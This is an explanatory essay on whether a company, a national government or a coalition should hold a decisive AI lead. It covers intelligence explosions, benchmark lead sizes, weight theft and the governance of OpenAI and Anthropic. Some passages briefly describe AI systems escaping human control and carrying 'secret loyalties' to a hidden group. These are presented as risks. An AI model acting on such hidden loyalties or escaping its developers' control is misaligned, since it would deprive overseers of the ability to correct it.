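# Which Actor Should Hold a Decisive AI Lead: A Company, a National Government or a Coalition

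## What is a decisive AI lead, and who could hold one?

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence large enough that its holder could prevail over all its rivals together. Nobody has one yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. People take the possibility seriously because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building better ones, and a developer whose systems did this faster than everyone else's might pull too far ahead to catch. The holder could be a private company, the US government, a partnership of the two, a coalition of democracies or a body that represents the whole world.

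### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea as "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass human intelligence, where it means technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a holder with no wish to rule anyone still has the advantage. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on everyone else's defences. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be today, and adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. A country with enough nuclear missiles can ruin its rivals, but it does not dominate them as long as they can ruin it in return.

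In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed the United States of 1945 as a historical case of a decisive lead, since it alone had atom bombs. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might not have broken it. Grace distinguished the country from the people who built its weapons. Even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, she argued, a small group inside the project could hardly have done so.

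### The terms

Most accounts of how someone might gain a decisive lead involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, requires it to do essentially all economically useful tasks, and more cheaply than the relevant experts. A few people say AGI has already arrived, and on a loose definition they may be right. Yet nobody has gained a decisive lead from it, which suggests that what comes after AGI matters more than when someone declares it.

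An intelligence explosion might follow, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which are better at research in turn, so that progress greatly accelerates. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Rendall and colleagues point out that this feedback loop need not be limited to software, because AI could also improve chips and how they are made. The end result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

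An explosion in technological progress would make a lead of any given length more valuable, because the leader would advance further in that time. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if scaling continues without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress. That is a large advantage, but probably not enough to dominate the world. A decisive lead would require a longer gap or even faster progress. Sceptics doubt that progress would speed up even tenfold, because new ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

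Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sketches what might follow if an intelligence explosion came and one project was well ahead. The project's board would decide what its AI obeys or values, and so would control the AI and whatever it builds. With superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. This scenario, which Forethought calls speculative, depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. It also depends on the AI doing as the board wishes, because no one, including the developer, would hold the lead if the AI escaped human control.

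The frontier means the most capable AI models of the time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. Few organisations can afford to. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at \$10–100 million and expected it to reach \$10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. He estimated that the computing cluster costs roughly ten times as much as the run. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and copying them costs next to nothing.

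This is why proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to many actors, is a persistent worry. It can happen through theft, open release, or other developers building the same capabilities independently. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the security standard that RAND, a think tank, describes as likely to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, let alone a hostile state.

### Owning, commanding, regulating, benefiting

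People who argue about who should "have" AGI often treat four questions as one: who owns the project, who commands it, who regulates it, and who receives the benefits. Each question can have a different answer, and almost any combination is possible.

A government can own part of an AI company without controlling it. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a separate public fund should hold any such stake, with few or no votes and no special power over the models' output. A government can also take charge of a project in which it holds no shares. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the Defense Production Act may allow the US president to compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and to direct scarce supplies towards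 them.

A regulator has less power over an AI company than whoever commands it. The regulator can forbid a training run or delay a release, but does not choose what the company builds next. People can also benefit from a lead without controlling it, just as eligible Alaskans receive a dividend from a fund that grew out of the state's natural resources without controlling the companies that extract them.

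The separation helps people who design institutions. In the international project that Forethought proposes, governments hold the votes, contracted companies build the AI, private investors may buy non-voting shares, and countries outside the project receive some of the equity if they stop training frontier models. Combining the roles has a drawback. Kalash warns that officials may hesitate to investigate a developer in which their government holds shares.

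### The possible arrangements

In the arrangement closest to the present one, private companies decide what to build and governments set limits. According to Belfield, by 2024 those limits had begun to include notice before a large training run, information about security, reports on big data centres and the results of safety tests. He thinks they could grow into a requirement for prior approval, as with rocket launches. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, develops a version in which investors and states worldwide can buy shares in the companies that build AGI. He describes the status quo as an imperfect and partial approximation of his model.

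A US government project would go much further. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The fullest version would combine centralisation, in which all American frontier development is merged into one project, with nationalisation, in which the government takes ownership or direct command. A government could do either without the other. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) take the project's aim to be unilateral American control over AI development worldwide. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone.

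In a public-private partnership, companies keep building AI while the state pays part of the bill, provides security and sets conditions. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which he concedes is notorious for running late and over budget. The US government leads it, Lockheed Martin and its subcontractors build the aircraft, and allied countries contribute money in return for graded access to technology, contracts and deliveries. A partnership can gradually become soft nationalisation, in which companies stay formally private but can no longer refuse the government's demands, because it has gained control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes and licensing.

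A coalition of democracies would jointly own and oversee a project, almost certainly with the United States as the largest member. Its advocates hope that each government would insist on checks against the others. But a coalition would be harder for outsiders to check than a single country. Forethought notes that a single leading country would still depend on foreign suppliers of chip-making equipment, who could threaten to withhold it. A coalition could contain the whole supply chain and would also have more military power. By the same reasoning, a private company is the least likely of the three to keep a decisive lead for itself, since its own government could take control.

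A worldwide body, most likely under the United Nations, would have the broadest claim to speak for humanity and the best chance of including China. But it would be subject to the Security Council, where a single veto can block action. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Countries can share CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because its results have little military use, but frontier AI has a great deal. A more modest proposal is a worldwide agency that only inspects other people's projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It would regulate whoever holds the lead rather than hold the lead itself.

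Finally, there may be no decisive lead, because competitors could catch up. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless capabilities jumped rapidly and took most of the world by surprise. Barnett and Scher describe two more deliberate ways to prevent a decisive lead. They recommend that countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, then agree to a halt. Alternatively, each country could threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, which might keep progress slow or start a war.

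### What one developer fixes and what it breaks

The basic trade-off is between proliferation and power concentration, in which a few people can act without effective checks from others. With many developers, there are more security systems that can fail and more ways for someone with bad intentions to reach a dangerous model. A race to the bottom is also more likely, with each developer cutting safety effort for fear that another will overtake it. Merging the developers into one project reduces some of these risks, but it also removes the rival engineers who are best able to catch the project misbehaving. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions secret loyalties in particular, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve one person or group against its official users. These would probably be easier to install with no competing experts to look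 for them. Customers would also lose, because a monopolist has less reason to sell its best systems.

Forethought is more confident about the drawback of a single project than about the benefit. Such a project would be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target, so the net effect on theft is unclear.

Barnett and Scher's risk ratings show a trade-off between misuse and bad lock-in, meaning a lasting tyranny or something like it. They rate a world of lightly regulated companies "high" for misuse and "mid" for lock-in, and a US national project "low" for misuse and "high" for lock-in. They rate both "high" for loss of control. These are two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but if the last rating is right, the number of developers matters less than the rest of the argument implies.

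Six criteria cover most of what people disagree about. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them. Proliferation and power concentration are risks that trade off against each other. Legitimacy is whether people widely accept the arrangement as fair, including people who had no part in it. Speed is whether the project can stay ahead of its rivals, which would let it slow down when its systems become dangerous. Feasibility is whether the arrangement could come about.

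Belfield uses a similar list to rank three kinds of Western project: private companies, a national project and a US-led allied partnership.

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Avoiding armed conflict | Allied | Private | National |
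| Resistance to misuse by the holder | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The allied partnership ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility, but the ranks don't show how large the gaps are. If the partnership is only slightly less feasible than the alternatives, the table is a strong argument for it. The other six rows hardly matter if it is nearly impossible. Belfield acknowledges that the field has no consensus on any of this.

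### Who runs the frontier now

Companies build the leading AI models. In ten days of November 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba each released a new flagship model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models that year from the three American companies and Meta. In *AI*, the investor and commentator Parekh (2026) calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic, a public company he values at about \$1.2 trillion, and OpenAI, a private one he values at about \$1.25 trillion. That seems too narrow, because a Google model held first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

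The companies also decide who gets the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. Baidu, in China, instead published the weights of a cheaper model.

No government or international body is publicly known to run a frontier AI project. A secret project is possible but would be hard to hide, because frontier training needs enormous data centres and chips that only a handful of firms can make. Governments can regulate the AI industry, and they have a growing financial interest in it. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Kalash cites reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for public support.

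## Could any actor get far enough ahead for the choice to matter?

The leading AI companies are close together and often overtake one another. If that continues, nobody will hold a decisive lead. The worry is that once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

### How the first project could end up governing

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how an AGI project's board could end up governing the world because it has final authority over the AGI. Any set of instructions will sometimes be unclear or need changing, and the board is the obvious authority to settle such cases, for the AGI and then for its successors. If those successors become superintelligent and nobody restrains the project quickly, the board would decide for a time what happens to the world. It could give up that power by publishing the model weights or handing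 them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Other countries might provide that check by threatening war or withholding chip-making parts until the leading country shares the weights. Forethought thinks such threats might fail if the explosion is fast, long and self-contained, and that nobody can yet rule out an explosion of that kind.

Forethought's tentative advice on who should run the project follows from taking that possibility seriously. Forethought prefers governments to a company because corporate boards were not designed to wield political power and have not been tested at it. An AGI that obeys the chief executive could make that person a dictator. One that obeys the board is safer, but the chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even a board that keeps control answers to a few large shareholders. Forethought also expects that if a company ran the project,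 a government would step in anyway, hastily and without its allies.

The paper prefers several governments to one because the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. It gives three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to a vote of all countries. First, the United States is unlikely to give up that much power. Second, in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. Third, moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only about one. This third argument is the weakest because it treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, which the billions of people left out have little reason to accept.

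There is also a tension in preferring governments, because Forethought itself considers a company the least likely candidate to become a world government. A company is subject to a stronger state, while a government project has no such superior. The advice therefore suits someone who thinks a world government may emerge and wants a tolerable one, but someone who mainly wants to prevent one could reach the opposite conclusion. Forethought says only that the scenario makes these features more desirable, not that they are best all things considered.

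### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, if two developers make the same progress but one is four months behind, the gap between them is about 5 points. About 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later.

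Now suppose AI starts to speed up AI research. The leader's pace rises smoothly over a year to ten times its present level, then stays there. The follower goes through the same acceleration four months later.

| Months since the speed-up began | Leader's pace (points a year) | Follower's pace (points a year) | Gap in time | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 4 months | 5 points |
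| 6 | 47 | 22 | 4 months | 11 points |
| 12 | 150 | 70 | 4 months | 35 points |
| 16 | 150 | 150 | 4 months | 50 points |

The follower's lag in time never grows, but the gap in capability becomes ten times as large. Fifty points is about one and a half times the improvement from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which took the whole industry three years.

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows whether 50 points on a benchmark index would let anyone disarm an army, and a real follower might catch up or fall further behind. Some people also expect more than tenfold. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

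The time it takes to build each generation of AI also matters. A follower four months behind the leader is one generation behind if each generation takes four months, but about seventeen behind if each takes a week. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot head towards infinity in a finite time unless this generation time shrinks towards zero. In practice it will stop shrinking at some point, and the most explosive phase would probably end there, though the leader could still gain a great deal before then.

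### How large the leads are now

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

These are changes of model, though, and the new leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores less than half a point higher. The seven-week figure therefore understates how long a company can stay ahead.

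The competition was still close in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, but the company's own results showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on the AutomationBench test, by 53.9 per cent to 51.4, according to TecAdmin.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026. To estimate the lag in months, it checked for each day how recently the frontier had been no better than the best open model, allowing for statistical error. Without that allowance the lag is six months, which fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points is a little over six months of progress at the present pace. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers could not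 practise on, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

Chinese developers are about as close. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours export controls on chips. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead at about seven months and attributes it to roughly ten times as much computing power. If that is right, a tenfold advantage in the most important input currently produces a lead of little more than half a year.

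None of this comes close to a decisive lead. But these rankings cover models that outsiders can test, and a company could be further ahead in private. It would have good reason to keep a system that was very good at AI research to itself.

### Whether AI research has begun to feed on itself

Part of this dispute is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some people use the term whenever AI helps to build better AI, which it clearly does. Others reserve it for full automation or for growth faster than exponential, as METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask a more precise question, which is whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing.

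They answer yes if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research effort × research gain per index point × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

One analysis puts the return to research effort at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the capability gain at about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The main unknown is the research gain per point, which would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would cross that threshold if the upgrade made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

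Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rose 9 per cent with each point, compounded. Passing the test would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

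The estimate is only partly reassuring because it averages over more than a year in which the tools improved a great deal. The latest point may be worth much more than the first, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the figure is rising. They cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Epoch AI also reports signs of a rise at OpenAI. On about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged code that would have taken very high effort, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

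Some people expect the loop to take off. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. That would not guarantee an explosion, because experiments need computing power however clever the researcher is, and the easy improvements may run out. AI may also get better at raising benchmark scores without finding the ideas that matter most. But two of the paper's nine authors wrote in a note for METR that they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

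Who could gain from the loop also depends on what inputs it needs. Forethought argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Such a loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, so it is the version most likely to produce a decisive lead. A loop that needed new chips and factories would give suppliers time to bargain and governments time to react.

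It may be hard to tell when the self-improvement loop has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. A developer's number could pass 1 before anyone sees a speed-up, and progress could be fast while the number stays below 1. So steady progress today is only weak evidence that the loop has not started.

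### How theft can erase a lead

Whoever copies the weights has the model, so a theft in month 12 of the table above would erase the entire 35-point lead. If the stolen model could do AI research, the thief would also have the means to improve it.

But the thief would not have the leader's data centres. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. With so few chips, a thief would run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, and would fall behind again. The faster the leader was improving, the sooner the stolen copy would be out of date. At 150 points a year, the leader would gain another 35 points in under three months. One theft might therefore not be enough, but a spy who could copy each new model would keep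 the thief level with the leader for as long as the access lasted.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. US officials accused the makers of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model released in 2026, of doing this, though Transformer notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

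Theft of the leading model's weights may not spread power widely, because if only one state steals them, two actors are far ahead instead of one. Open release spreads a model much further and is more likely to end a lead, but it also gives everyone dangerous capabilities.

### When it would matter less who leads

If progress stays near its present pace, a lead of a few months does not give anyone power over the rest of the world. Even then, the leader could extend its lead economically. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which the leader deploys its AI widely, reinvests the gains and gets steadily further ahead. This would probably take longer than an intelligence explosion, so governments and competitors would have more time to respond.

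The choice of actor would also matter less if rivals could copy each advance before the leader built much on it, or if turning capability into power took longer than the lead lasted. The essay series Situational Awareness imagines robot factories that turn out billions of drones, and expects militaries without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". If that takes years, a four-month lead is not enough unless the leader can stop its rivals from catching up. Forethought's scenario avoids this problem only by assuming that superintelligence could disarm or outmanoeuvre other powers much sooner.

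Outside suppliers could also limit the leader. If a project depends on them for chips, electricity or machine parts, they can demand a share of control before it becomes too powerful for them to refuse.

Finally, if the developer loses control of its AI, it no longer matters whose orders the AI was meant to follow, though the choice of developer would still have mattered, because a more careful one might have kept control.

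## Who controls a private AI company, and could they be held to account?

Private companies already lead in AI, and they have the advantage of growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from \$1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to \$17 billion a year later. Companies can also pay staff in shares, which no civil service can match. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The work itself also attracts people such as Jacob Tsimerman, who won the 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics and is leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

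A company can also refuse the government. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic \$2T debut on Wall Street*). If the state ran the project itself, only its own staff could object. This independence matters most to people who fear a state with overwhelming AI more than a company with it.

### The careful developer

Anthropic's founders also argue that if someone is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it is better for careful people to lead, because the leader has room to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems, and would not bend to business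 or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Anyone who trusts their own judgement can argue that they should lead the AI race. Ivo Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, describes a race in which the most alarmed people keep accelerating because they trust nobody else to lead. OpenAI was once the careful developer. Amodei wrote most of its charter before he and six colleagues left to found Anthropic, a new competitor. In 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and also moved to Anthropic. Such departures reduce the danger only if the more careful company takes the lead and stays careful.

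Outsiders also have little say in deciding which company is careful. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares an essay by Amodei with one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and finds that both present their companies as indispensable to a good future, although neither company answers to voters. Both chief executives claim in these essays to speak for humanity without a mandate from it, though two essays cannot show what the companies would do with a decisive lead.

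Anthropic's promise to take its time also has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz closely examines the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic could still delay an unsafe model under this plan, but it would be under great pressure to decide that the model was safe.

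### Who appoints the directors

A company's directors hire and dismiss its chief executive, so the people who choose the directors have the final say, at least on paper.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The Foundation, within an agreement with two state attorneys general |
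| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through its parent company, SpaceX | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Alphabet |

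Control is simplest at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, where whoever controls the parent company controls the AI, and no separate body has the job of putting the public first. Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, so he can outvote all other shareholders although he owns about an eighth of Meta. xAI's parent, SpaceX, concentrated power with Musk when it went public in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

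OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints and removes the corporation's directors and keeps veto rights, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. The Foundation would be a stronger check if different people ran the two bodies, but when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, the chief executive they are supposed to supervise.

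The attorneys general of California and Delaware provide the outside check. They oversee the nonprofit and made an agreement with OpenAI as part of the restructuring. That agreement may not be permanent. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to modify the agreement.

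### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They had the legal right to do so and no duty to increase profits for investors. But Microsoft, the main investor, wanted him back, and so did the venture capitalists and most of the staff, who held valuable shares. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend after the dismissal asking whether the same could happen at Anthropic.

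OpenAI's board could remove Altman, but it could not make the staff work for his replacement. Their threat to leave was credible because another company had the money and computers for them to continue the same work. Staff at a company with a decisive lead might not have that option. If AI did most of the research, the board could also withstand a walkout and might not have to reverse its decision. But a chief executive who controlled the AI would not need the staff either. The outcome would depend on whose instructions the AI followed, which a company's articles of incorporation cannot determine on their own.

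Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, examine people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. They argue that these guardians may damage their own cause by doing too much, and not only, as is usually feared, give in to investors and do too little.

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor, because they objected to sales in the occupied territories. In the fight that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It then gave the distributor what it needed to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the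 directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors.

Two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a case connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's directors worked with Unilever for two decades without open conflict, and say they persuaded it not to close a Vermont factory. It is hard to know whether OpenAI's mission would have fared better if the board had never acted.

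Fried and Reiter's stronger argument is that guardians at one or two companies may achieve little, because rivals without guardians will take whatever profitable opportunities those companies give up. A company with a decisive lead would have no such rivals, though, so its guardians' restraint would have much more effect.

### Anthropic's Trust after the listing

Anthropic tried a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to balance the public's interests with the shareholders'. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot dismiss Amodei directly, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

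Before the listing, critics doubted that the Trust had even this much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fried and Reiter call this provision a "kill switch", though the public did not know how large a majority of shareholders was needed to use it. They think the provision may be why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. It would also have made it risky for the trustees to do anything that cost investors a great deal of money.

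News reports agree that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at \$83 each, raising \$81.3 billion, and that trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The \$2 trillion value in many headlines was based on the opening price and included shares promised to employees. Counting those shares, the company was worth about \$1.75 trillion by the close, according to Gulf News.

The more important change was in the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the share classes described in the amended prospectus:

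- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- A single Class F share, held by the seven founders together, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist.
- A single Class T share lets the Trust elect and remove most of the board.
- Class N shares, mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, have no ordinary votes.
- Class E shares give employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters.

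The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their combined shares, so any four of them can outvote every public shareholder. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record \$2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the founders' combined stake at about 10 per cent. Four founders with roughly 6 per cent can therefore decide most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

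The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at \$111.50, breaching \$2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust kept its four seats after the listing. Public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust, which protects it from investors who care only about profit. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to supervise, can overrule it if the employees side with them.

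The founders' control would probably last through the period that matters most. Their special share expires eventually, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough of them have left, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. Stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from needing a fully independent committee to nominate directors, because the Trust controls the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

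### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise to help a rival was meant to prevent a race to the bottom in the final stage of AGI development. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. It could always answer that it was just as close, which is plausible while the leading companies overtake one another every few months. The charter is also a public statement rather than a contract with any rival, so Anthropic or Google probably could not sue for help.

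OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause and shows no sign of being about to. Its investors invested in a company that competes, and the events of 2023 suggest that they and the staff might resist if the board told them to work for Anthropic instead.

If OpenAI kept the promise, the leader would gain a second company's researchers and computers, and could use the longer lead to slow down. But it would also have one fewer independent rival able to check it.

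### The case for public ownership

All of these arrangements determine which private individuals are in charge. Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, objects to private individuals being in charge at all. He argues that governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons, and that they inspect and license civilian nuclear technology. Amodei himself has compared the most powerful AI systems to weaponisable nuclear material. Daalder concludes that governments should control such systems and perhaps own them. He suggests that the European Union could buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish. At the closing price on its first day of trading, the company would cost about eight times the EU's annual budget, and the founders could refuse to sell.

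In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies without paying their owners. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and treats public control as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or the owners rule. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but its powers over contracts and supplies fall far short of confiscation, and the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman also worries that the companies are becoming part of the security state. Nationalisation could make this worse by giving the security state direct command of the AI.

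Senator Bernie Sanders objected on similar democratic grounds in December 2025, when he called for a halt to building AI data centres so that democracy could catch up with the technology. A halt would limit what the owners can do, but it would not settle who should own the companies.

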